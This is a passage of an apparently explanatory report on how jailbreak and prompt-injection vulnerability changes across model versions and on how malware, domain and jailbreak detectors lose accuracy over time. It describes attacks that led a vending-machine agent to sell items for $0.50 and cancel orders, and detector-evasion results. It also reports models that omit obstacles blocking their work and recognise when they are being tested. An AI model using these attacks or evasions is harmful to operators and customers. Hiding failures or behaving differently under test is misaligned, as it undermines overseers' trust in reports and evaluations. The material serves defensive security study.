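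Hagendorff and colleagues expect a pattern they call *alignment regression*, in which people can use each new generation of reasoning models to undo the safety training of earlier models. Their experiment shows that this is possible, but it doesn't measure a trend over time, because all four attacking models date from roughly the same period.

An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to the ideal test. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained attacker and defender models against each other, mostly on prompt injection. In a smaller trial, they saved copies of both sides during training, then matched attackers from one stage with defenders from another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking each frozen defender.

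This supports the idea that a fixed model becomes easier to break as attackers improve, although here the attackers improved within a single training run. They had also practised on defenders from the same run, and such practice doesn't always carry over to other models. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker without letting the defender improve, it did well against that defender but worse against others.

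They also compared several attackers on one older target, GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. With a single attempt, the newer model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors. It did considerably better when it could try out attacks on the target first, and the finished attacker, GPT-Red, did better still. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so its lead over GPT-5.5 comes from training in how to attack rather than greater general ability. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

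GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that resembles the retailer's. The agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. The attacker only had to get the agent to misuse powers its owner had given it, not to reveal dangerous knowledge.

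Few fraudsters could build such an attacker today. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for the same stage of training its main models. GPT-Red also often had access to the target's full responses and the probabilities behind them, while somebody attacking the retailer would normally see only the replies. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in a similar test. But a model trained against one attacker may do less well against a different one.

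Attackers much weaker than their target still succeed occasionally. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used small open-weight attackers that would not refuse to take part, and tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. In the two types of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Claude Fable 5.1. The capability-gap trend predicts low rates when the target is far more capable than the attacker. Even so, Fable 5.1 alone produced 1,282 answers that at least four of five judge models confirmed as harmful.

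Attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, but Franco changed the attacker between the two tests, and the newer attacker may have raised the success rate by itself. The first two models, including Fable 5, faced an attacker with 32 billion parameters, while Fable 5.1 faced one with 27 billion parameters from a newer generation. Franco doubts that this explains the whole difference, partly because Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests in one type of attack, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target safer.

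Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco notes that nobody has done it. It would also directly test how well a fixed model resists a later attacker. When red-teamers get a new attacker, they usually test it on the latest model and not on the older snapshots that companies still use.

The newer tests support the first half of the capability-gap finding. Better attackers usually do better against the same target, provided they can stay on task. The claim that more capable targets are harder to break looks weaker, because differences in safety training can outweigh differences in capability. The old snapshot's risk therefore probably rises as attackers improve, but the retailer can't assume that a replacement with a higher exam score will bring the risk back down.

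### What the attacker gains from a broken model

So far, every successful attack has counted equally, however useful the model's answers were to the attacker. But a jailbreak's complicated instructions can make a model perform worse, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, measured this tax by comparing each model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak on five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The benchmarks were mainly in biology and used harmless exam questions in place of dangerous ones.

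When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when set to think for as long as possible. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

The loss in performance also depended on the type of task. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, so a skilled attacker may get nearly the full capability of the model. But a preliminary test of a multi-step agent task found an average loss of 40% with some of the jailbreaks, even for a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Jailbreaks may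 therefore reduce performance more in agents than in question-answering systems.

Anthropic compared models by capability, which doesn't always follow age. Haiku 4.5 came out several months after Claude Sonnet 4 but is less capable and generally lost more. When an older model is also weaker, though, it may be easier to break, which raises the risk, but less useful afterwards, which lowers it.

Suppose an attacker wants a correct answer to a difficult and dangerous technical question, and attacks succeed 71% of the time against an old model and 31% of the time against its replacement, as in the table. Suppose also that, once jailbroken, the old model answers such questions correctly 40% of the time and the replacement 85% of the time (these two figures are invented). The attacker would get a correct answer in about 28% of attempts on the old model and 26% on the new one. Retiring the old model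 would make almost no difference to this attacker, despite the large fall in the attack success rate.

This attacker may not need the old model. According to the curve, reliably breaking a snapshot takes a more capable attacker model, which may already contain more information about the subject, so the attacker could ask it directly. The old snapshot would help only if the attacker model refused to answer but still carried out the attack, as some reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests apparently did.

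A fraudster who wants a refund still has to get it from the retailer's agent. Approving a false claim requires little reasoning, so a jailbreak that ruins the agent's performance on hard biology questions may leave it fully able to issue the refund. If the figures in the table applied to refund fraud, replacing the old snapshot would cut the expected loss per attempted fraud by more than half, as long as the new agent had the same refund limit and access to customer records.

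## Whether newer versions are harder to attack

When a provider retires the retailer's snapshot, the retailer has to move to another model, usually the newer one the provider recommends. The move makes the agent more secure only if the replacement resists the attacks the retailer faces today better than the old snapshot does. A model that has become better at refusing questions about biological weapons may be no better at rejecting a false refund claim.

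Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks on older and newer versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The oldest date from 2023 and the newest from 2025, so the scores are little guide to products on sale today, but they do show how vulnerability to these attacks changed when developers released a new version.

### From one version to the next

Liu and colleagues tested each version in three ways. In the misclassification test, the model sorted sentences, for instance into positive and negative ones, after the instructions or the sentences had been altered to cause mistakes. In the jailbreak test, it received forbidden questions, first plainly and then through three automated attacks, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP. The third test concerned *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. The model had to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one, so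 guessing would score about 50%.

The table gives the percentage of forbidden questions each GPT version refused in the jailbreak test, from Liu and colleagues' published detailed results.

| Version | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
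| GPT-4, June 2023 | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

The three lines had seven updates in total. Five raised the refusal rate against all three attacks, although one of the gains was under a percentage point. The other two, each to the latest version in its line, lowered the rate against all three. A company that always moved to the newest GPT-3.5 would have seen the model's refusal rate against GPTFuzz fall from 56% to 25%.

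The largest drop in refusals came between model lines, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4's April 2024 version refused 63% of the questions under PAIR and 72% under TAP. The first GPT-4o, released a month later, refused 11% and 21%. Later versions of GPT-4o improved, but the last one still did worse against those two attacks than the oldest GPT-4 in the study. When a provider retires a whole line, customers often have to switch to a different line because no later version of the old one is available.

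The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did better on jailbreaks and worse elsewhere. It refused every plain forbidden question. But when it had to label unaltered sentences as positive or negative, it got only 19% right, while the other two versions got 87% and 74%. Guessing would get about half right, so the model can't simply have been bad at judging sentences. Liu and colleagues found that its replies often weren't in the required format. That would break an application that expects a one-word answer, but it isn't the same as an attacker fooling the model. On the hallucination test, it chose the correct answer to factual questions 55% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor and 69% for its successor. It did slightly better than its predecessor on summaries.

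Liu and colleagues suspected that new safety measures had caused the decline, so they tried to reproduce it by giving a small Qwen model extra training on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then resisted all three attacks better but got worse at three of the five sorting tasks. An update that makes the retailer's agent harder to jailbreak might therefore also make it worse at telling genuine complaints from suspicious ones, which the retailer also relies on for security.

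Newer Qwen models became much better at refusing plain harmful requests but hardly better at resisting attacks. In the smallest size, refusals of plain requests rose from 25% to 91% between versions 1.5 and 3, while refusals under the TAP attack rose from 18% to 19%. In the largest size, refusals of plain requests rose from 22% to 92% between versions 1.5 and 2.5, while refusals under the PAIR attack fell from 35% to 15%. Testing these upgrades with only a few plain requests would have greatly overstated their resistance to attack.

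The Llama figures are harder to interpret. The smallest version of the first Llama model "rejected" 97% of the plain forbidden questions, although Meta had not trained it to refuse anything. It probably gave rambling or irrelevant answers, which the judge (GPT-4) would have marked as harmless. The versions that Meta had prepared for conversation are a better comparison. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the largest of these became slightly more resistant to GPTFuzz and PAIR, but its refusals under TAP fell from 57% to 47%, and its refusals of plain questions from 100% to 91%.

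### Newer models and stronger safeguards

More recent evidence includes at least one very large improvement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Breaking the first system took ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

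The Institute doesn't name the two systems or say that the same developer made both, so it may be comparing companies rather than successive versions. Both tests also concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. The Institute found much less progress in other areas, and its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

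Some of the improvement came from outside the models. The Institute credits better safety training, but also monitors that check conversations as they happen and faster fixes once someone finds a jailbreak. A provider could put the same monitors in front of an older model, and retiring that model would then give customers less than the full forty-fold improvement.

The Institute also compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). This is a much weaker connection than Panfilov and colleagues found when they used models as attackers, though it fits the exceptions among the early Llama models. The Institute thinks the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

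In a July 2026 test, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break in every area tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. All four were leading models at the time, so a customer can evidently learn very little about a model's security from its release date without also knowing who made it.

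FAR.AI points out that developers have usually described their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor. A model can be a real improvement on its predecessor and still cost $58 to break. The retailer's best replacement may come from a different provider, although switching would take more work.

### Older and newer models under the same attacks

The nearest recent equivalent to the work of Liu and colleagues comes from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could read the model's replies and adapt. The set included four pairs of older and newer models:

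| Older model | Multi-turn attack success | Newer model | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5% | GPT-5.4 | 24.7% |
| Nova Lite | 28.9% | Nova 2 Lite | 7.9% |

Only Amazon's Nova clearly improved. With 466 attacks per model, the small differences for Sonnet and GPT could easily be chance. The increase for Opus would be unlikely to arise by chance if the attacks were independent, but they weren't, because Conley and Chang made an average of nearly five attacks per conversation. It is best to treat that increase as a warning and test again.

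Single prompts, however, succeeded less often against the newer model, at 2.7% for GPT-5.4 compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.2. With more than 2,000 prompts per model, that difference is probably real. OpenAI seems to have made the newer model harder to break in one message but no harder to break over a conversation. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate for multi-turn attacks of all 15 models, yet about a third of single prompts succeeded against it. Which model is safer for a customer's agent could therefore depend on whether the agent holds long conversations or answers one message at a time.

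A model's size and reasoning mode sometimes mattered more than its version. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and 43% of the time with it on. Within the GPT-5.4 release, attacks succeeded about half as often against the two smaller models as against the largest. A retailer that moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Mini would have cut the attack success rate from 23.5% to 12.2%, while one that moved to the full GPT-5.4 would have seen no measurable improvement. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a customer would normally add, so rates in a finished product could be quite different.

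### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also cause damage when nobody is attacking it, and a new version can also be better in one respect and worse in another here. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

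The second result could matter as much to the retailer as the first. An agent that can't open a customer's order record, and doesn't say so, might approve a refund without checking the claim. A jailbreak test wouldn't reveal this problem. The remedy in Codex suggests that the retailer might be able to fix some of it by changing its own instructions, but it would first have to know that the new model had the problem.

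Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes a finding from the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so part of an apparent improvement over an older model could come from the newer one being better at recognising tests. If this trend continues, comparisons between versions will become harder to trust.

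### Changes behind an unchanged name

Customers who use an alias may not know which version they are getting. Liu and colleagues happened to be testing an alias when it moved to a new snapshot. From late January 2024, they repeated the misclassification test every week on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 alias and on GPT-4. On 16 February, OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the one from January 2024. GPT-3.5's results changed abruptly between 12 and 19 February, with accuracy falling on three of the five tasks and rising on another. GPT-4's results hardly changed over the same weeks.

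The weekly tests did not include jailbreaks, but the earlier table covers both snapshots. It suggests that customers on the alias got a model that refused far more plain questions (98% instead of 71%) and resisted GPTFuzz better, but not PAIR or TAP. Someone who noticed only the lower accuracy would have concluded that the service had got worse.

People had argued publicly over much the same thing the year before. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had quietly made the model worse.

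The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell by less, from 84% to 51%. Their coding test had a similar problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the code as a failure because it no longer ran exactly as written.

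Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the model's behaviour had changed but disputed that its abilities had declined. Either way, software that directly ran code written by GPT-4 would have broken. The June version was better on security, though. A well-known jailbreak got answers from GPT-4 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. For GPT-3.5, the rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

The service can also get worse while the model stays the same. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how the company distributed requests among servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to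 English questions. The third came from a bug in the software that picks the next word.

Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its own tests had missed the problems users were noticing. The faults overlapped and affected different customers at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic wrote about the quality of answers and gave no figures for jailbreaks, but a fault in how a model picks words could plausibly affect refusals too.

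### Finding the cause of a worse result

If the retailer's agent starts approving more false claims, the retailer will need a fixed set of test messages, with saved results from earlier runs, to find out why. It should send each message several times because a model's answers vary.

If the agent uses an alias, the retailer can first check whether the provider has pointed it to a different snapshot, then run the same messages on the old and new snapshots if the old one is still available. If the agent uses a dated snapshot, a sudden decline more likely comes from a serving fault or a change to the provider's classifiers, particularly if only some requests go wrong or the same snapshot works normally through another cloud company. Moving to a newer model might not help, because it could run on the same faulty servers.

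If the old messages still give the old results, the retailer should look at how the new cases differ. Fraudsters may have found a better approach, or somebody may have changed the test, as Franco did by using a newer attacker on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Running the new attack on the old model would show how much of the difference comes from the attack, but the retailer can do this only until the provider retires the old model.

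### How often newer means more secure

Newer versions do best on plain harmful requests. In every GPT and Qwen line that Liu and colleagues tested, the last version refused more of them than the first. Elsewhere, the biggest gains are against biological misuse, where some developers have added several layers of protection.

Within a single line of models, newer versions are more secure against adaptive attackers somewhat more often than not, but the exceptions can be large. Two of the seven GPT updates made every attack more successful. Of the newer models in Cisco's four pairs, one was clearly more secure, two were about the same, and one may have been less secure. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which is closer to the change a customer must make when a model is retired, made two of the three attacks far more successful. None of these tests measured refund fraud or the theft of customer records.

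The retailer therefore has reason to expect a modest improvement from a newer model, but it should still test both versions on its own refund cases, over whole conversations, with the settings and filters it plans to use. If the replacement does worse, it makes sense to stay on the old snapshot while looking for something better, though a fixed retirement date limits how long the retailer can do that.

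## How security classifiers lose accuracy after training

The evidence so far has come from testing one model against different attackers, or from comparing one model with another. Security classifiers, which sort inputs into harmful and harmless, allow a more direct test of ageing. Researchers have years of dated inputs, such as apps, web addresses and prompts, so they can train a classifier on one year's data, leave it unchanged, and score it on data from each later month.

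Ageing should also show up clearly in security classifiers because attackers deliberately change their harmful inputs. Malware authors who find that a detector blocks their app will alter the app, a problem that a classifier of cat photos doesn't face.

### Malware and the order of time

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, tested two malware detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin is a fairly simple statistical classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same information about each app. Their scores are *F1* scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

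F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kan and colleagues tested two Android malware classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on apps from 2014 to 2018. They measured F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high. When they mixed all five years and split the apps at random into training and test data, as researchers commonly do, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, the average scores fell to 0.50 and 0.49.

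A random split lets the detector train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts members of each family in both the training and test data. In real use, a family that first appears next year has no members in this year's training data. Kan and colleagues therefore require every training example to be older than every test example.

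They also require harmless and malicious test apps to come from the same period, because otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, because one that is mostly malware has few harmless apps for the detector to flag by mistake.

To put a detector's whole decline into one number, Kan and colleagues use the *area under time*. Let P(k) be the score in test month k, and N the number of months. The measure averages each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results:

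AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.40 in four successive months (invented figures). The averages of neighbouring months are 0.87, 0.77 and 0.55. The mean of these three averages is 0.73, which is the detector's area under time. A perfect detector would get 1.

A detector with the same four scores in reverse order would also get 0.73, although it would be improving. Calculating the measure for shorter periods as well can show whether a detector is getting better or worse. Drebin scored 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. Most of its errors were missed malware. Over the four years, about three quarters of its alarms were correct on average, but it caught only 39% of the malware.

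*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in more recent data, a collection of 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Six detectors that examined the apps' code and declared permissions scored 0.89 to 0.92 on apps from the same period as their training data. They scored 0.39 to 0.44 on later apps and 0.28 to 0.36 on those furthest in time from the training data, though results varied widely from year to year.

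Kamol and colleagues also measured how well the detectors ranked apps, which is roughly the chance that a malicious app gets a higher risk score than a harmless one. This measure fell much less, from 97–98% to 80–85% on the most distant apps, so part of the decline may have come from a cut-off score that no longer suited the data. A detector's owner can move the cut-off without retraining, but needs recent labelled examples to know where to put it.

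Labelling new samples is the main obstacle to keeping a detector current. According to *CITADEL* (2025), more than 300,000 new samples of Android malware appear each month, and an analyst can review about 80 a day. Labelling them all would take roughly 180 full-time analysts.

### When harmless inputs change too

Malware often needs to contact whoever controls it. Defenders could block a single fixed web address, so some malware generates long lists of addresses by formula and tries them in turn. For *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected nine years of these machine-generated domain names, along with lists of popular legitimate ones. They trained detectors on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them, unchanged, on each year from 2020 to 2025. The table shows the results for three existing detectors and the one they developed.

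| Detector | False alarms, 2020 | False alarms, 2025 | Misses, 2020 | Misses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | 3.8% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| MIT | 2.3% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| M-ResNet + B-cos | 4.0% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| DRIFT | 3.3% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

The false alarms grew faster than the misses, even though legitimate website owners weren't trying to fool the detectors. About a third of the names on a list of the million most popular sites change within a year. New businesses invent new kinds of names, and Lee and colleagues found that detectors also made mistakes on foreign words and acronyms, such as the initials of a Serbian city's bus service. A guardrail in front of the retailer's agent could likewise block more genuine customers over time, as they start to write about new products or in other languages.

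Endgame's false-alarm rate rose by only about one percentage point between 2020 and 2023, then more than doubled in 2024. Some of that jump may come from the data, because one of the two lists of legitimate names ended in 2022, leaving Lee and colleagues with far fewer new names afterwards. If the jump is real, a company that checked the detector in 2023 would have had no warning of it.

Retraining once a year helped only briefly at first. Detectors trained on names from 2023 started well but got worse within a year or two. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues updated four detectors every year, which reduced the decline. Giving an existing detector one pass through the newest year's data generally worked better than training a new one from scratch on all the years. The team's own detector did best in every test year, even though they updated only its last layers.

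### Keeping up is not the same as resisting evasion

Some malware looks new because software in general has changed, and some because its author disguised it to get past a detector. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined whether preparing a detector for one of these also prepares it for the other. The study followed seven types of Android malware detector over three years and tested them against an automated attacker that disguised malware. The table gives the average results for different ways of training the detectors. The middle column shows a version of area under time for ordinary apps, and the last column how often the attacker got through, also averaged over time.

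| Training | Area under time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on ordinary apps | 0.27 | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates with 400 recent apps | 0.50 | 88.5% |
| Once, including disguised malware | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| Once, including disguised malware, then monthly updates with ordinary apps | 0.48 | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates with both ordinary apps and disguised malware | 0.49 | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the score on ordinary apps but barely hindered the attacker. Training on disguised malware, which stopped almost every attack, did little to maintain accuracy on ordinary apps over time. McFadden and colleagues call accuracy over time and resistance to attack "largely orthogonal", meaning that an improvement in one is a poor predictor of improvement in the other.

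The fourth row shows a risk in updating guardrails. The detectors had been trained to resist disguised malware, but routine updates with ordinary apps made them lose some of this ability. Only updates that included both disguised malware and ordinary apps preserved the detectors' ability to handle both. Even the 0.8% applies to an attacker that did not change during the three years, and a real attacker would probably adapt.

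So retraining the retailer's fraud filter on last month's refund claims would help it keep up with changes in how customers write, but might not help against someone who rewords a false claim until the filter accepts it.

### A jailbreak detector that labels its own data

Jailbreak detectors have a much shorter history than malware detectors. The best collection of dated prompts, from Piet and colleagues, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Their frozen detector missed more and more jailbreaks over nine months.

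The dates of many of the jailbreaks are partly simulated. About 3,000 examples come from only 76 jailbreaks on the JailbreakChat website, each combined with various harmful requests. Piet and colleagues drew ten examples at random for each day in the period, favouring jailbreaks that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly. The collection therefore shows how the popularity of jailbreaks changed, assuming people used the ones they voted for. About 900 more examples came from dated posts on forums and similar sites.

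Piet and colleagues then tried to keep the detector current without paying people to label new prompts. Their method, *self-training*, works as follows:

1. People label the first month's prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels the next week's prompts itself.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data, treats the detector's labels as correct, and retrains it.
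4. The new detector labels the following week's prompts, and so on.

This works when attacks change gradually. A slightly altered jailbreak is still similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label it correctly. After training on that version, the detector can recognise the next alteration, which it might have missed before.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed about 4% of the jailbreaks over the test period. Weekly self-training reduced the share missed to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with correct human labels. The low false-positive rate matters because most messages are harmless. If the retailer received 10,000 harmless messages a day, a rate of 0.1% would block about ten of them, compared with a hundred at 1%.

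Self-training depends on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week's prompts instead of the first month's, the detector could not achieve a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training, 4.4% with monthly self-training, and 4.5% with self-training every two months, the same as a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels kept the share of missed jailbreaks between 0.2% and 0.4% on all three schedules.

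A detector retrained on its own labels also fails on attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. It labels them harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from their collection. Of the attacks that obtained harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

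A method that looks at an attack's effect instead of its wording worked better. When the main model gives a harmful answer, the system checks whether the same attack gets a small test model to answer other forbidden requests. This caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of attack. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so it is better suited to alerting people to new attacks than to replacing the detector.

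A detector's confidence scores may not reveal which attacks it misses. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, setting each one's cut-off on ordinary prompts and keeping it unchanged for other types of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type, but in every case their average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was at least 99%. Sending only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have caught almost none of the missed attacks.

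Biswas compared types of attack rather than attacks from different dates, so his results don't measure ageing, but they do suggest which new attacks a guardrail is likely to miss. The detectors reacted mainly to harmful-sounding words and overlooked instructions that sounded innocent. A hidden instruction to mark an order as returned, for example, contains no harmful-sounding words.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for new attacks in a series of prompts instead of judging each prompt separately. Their monitor compares the latest ten attack prompts with every attack method it knows, and it raises an alarm if three checks in a row find no method that explains them. After that, the system sends everything in the series for stricter review. This monitor and a similar one that uses the whole history caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks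 that had originally succeeded when they were added to two existing guardrails, which stayed unchanged.

The ten-prompt monitor recognised only 46% of the new attack methods, and the monitor with the longer memory recognised 65%. Both also need access to the main model's internal calculations. The provider of a hosted model could use these monitors, but the retailer could not unless it ran an open-weight model itself.

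### Updating the guardrail and keeping the model

The Chinese security company Sangfor uses AI agents for much of this updating work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its guardrail, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to detect a new threat. Sangfor's staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes them about two hours. One agent then writes some 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Another checks them and selects more of those that the current guardrail gets wrong. A third trains a new version and decides whether to release it. The new version must score at least 0.95 on the new threat and lose no more than 0.05 on any earlier one.

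An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to cover 15 new threats, and the agents handled 14 of them without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language for which the agents could not write good training data. The guardrail also retained what it had learned. Its score on requests for help with gambling rose from 0.52 to 0.99 after the relevant update and was still 0.98 two updates later.

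Two of the authors work for Sangfor, which sells the guardrail, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. Most of the tests for new threats use the company's own traffic. As a check, Ming and colleagues recreated three published types of attack that they had not used in training. The original guardrail scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on these, and the final one scored between 0.92 and 0.97.

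The 16 to 24 hours begin when staff start work on the threat, not when the first attack gets through. The retailer might lose money on several false refunds before anyone noticed a pattern, and it might take even longer to collect 30 examples. Sangfor's system also handles only single messages and exchanges, while the retailer's agent holds whole conversations.

Even so, the guardrail can change every week while the main model stays the same. Sangfor trains each new version in about six hours on eight processors, far too little computing to train a leading general-purpose model. The retailer could install the new version without retesting how its agent answers every kind of question, though it should check that the guardrail doesn't block more genuine customers. Replacing the main model takes more work and may also make the guardrail's thresholds unsuitable.

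Retraining a guardrail every week or month is a form of scheduled replacement, and the schedule works well here. Each new version does the same job as the last and costs little, and operators can restore the old one if the new one is worse. A schedule suits gradual change, which may go unnoticed until missed attacks accumulate. A wholly new attack requires an update as soon as someone finds it, because retraining a detector on its own mistaken outputs will not correct them, however often it is done.

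Developers can also update a defence without training a model, by giving it reports of past threats to consult. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested tools that look for malicious code in npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Two of the tools used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which asked the model to examine the code and then check its own findings, caught 44% of 6,420 malicious packages. IntelGuard, which first looked up similar cases in a collection drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports, caught 94%.

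The owner of such a tool could add last week's threats to the collection without changing the model. The 94% may be somewhat too high if any of the reports described packages in the test, which is the same problem that Kan and colleagues found with random splits. But the comparison shows that a fixed model can become a much better detector when given better information.

### How far this applies to general-purpose models

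These results apply most directly where a general-purpose model is used as a classifier, as when the retailer's agent decides whether a refund claim is genuine. If typical false claims in 2027 differ from those in 2025, the agent may miss more of them for the same reasons that Drebin missed new malware, even if nobody jailbreaks it.

Studies of frozen detectors are a poorer guide to how often jailbreaks will work on the agent itself. Malware authors have to keep changing their programs because detectors are updated to recognise them. But if the agent runs on a fixed snapshot of a model, attackers who have a working jailbreak have little reason to invent another unless a guardrail blocks it. Piet and colleagues think that jailbreaks changed during 2023 partly because providers had trained their models to resist the old ones. A frozen detector may therefore miss more jailbreaks over time because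 the main models have improved, as well as because attackers have.

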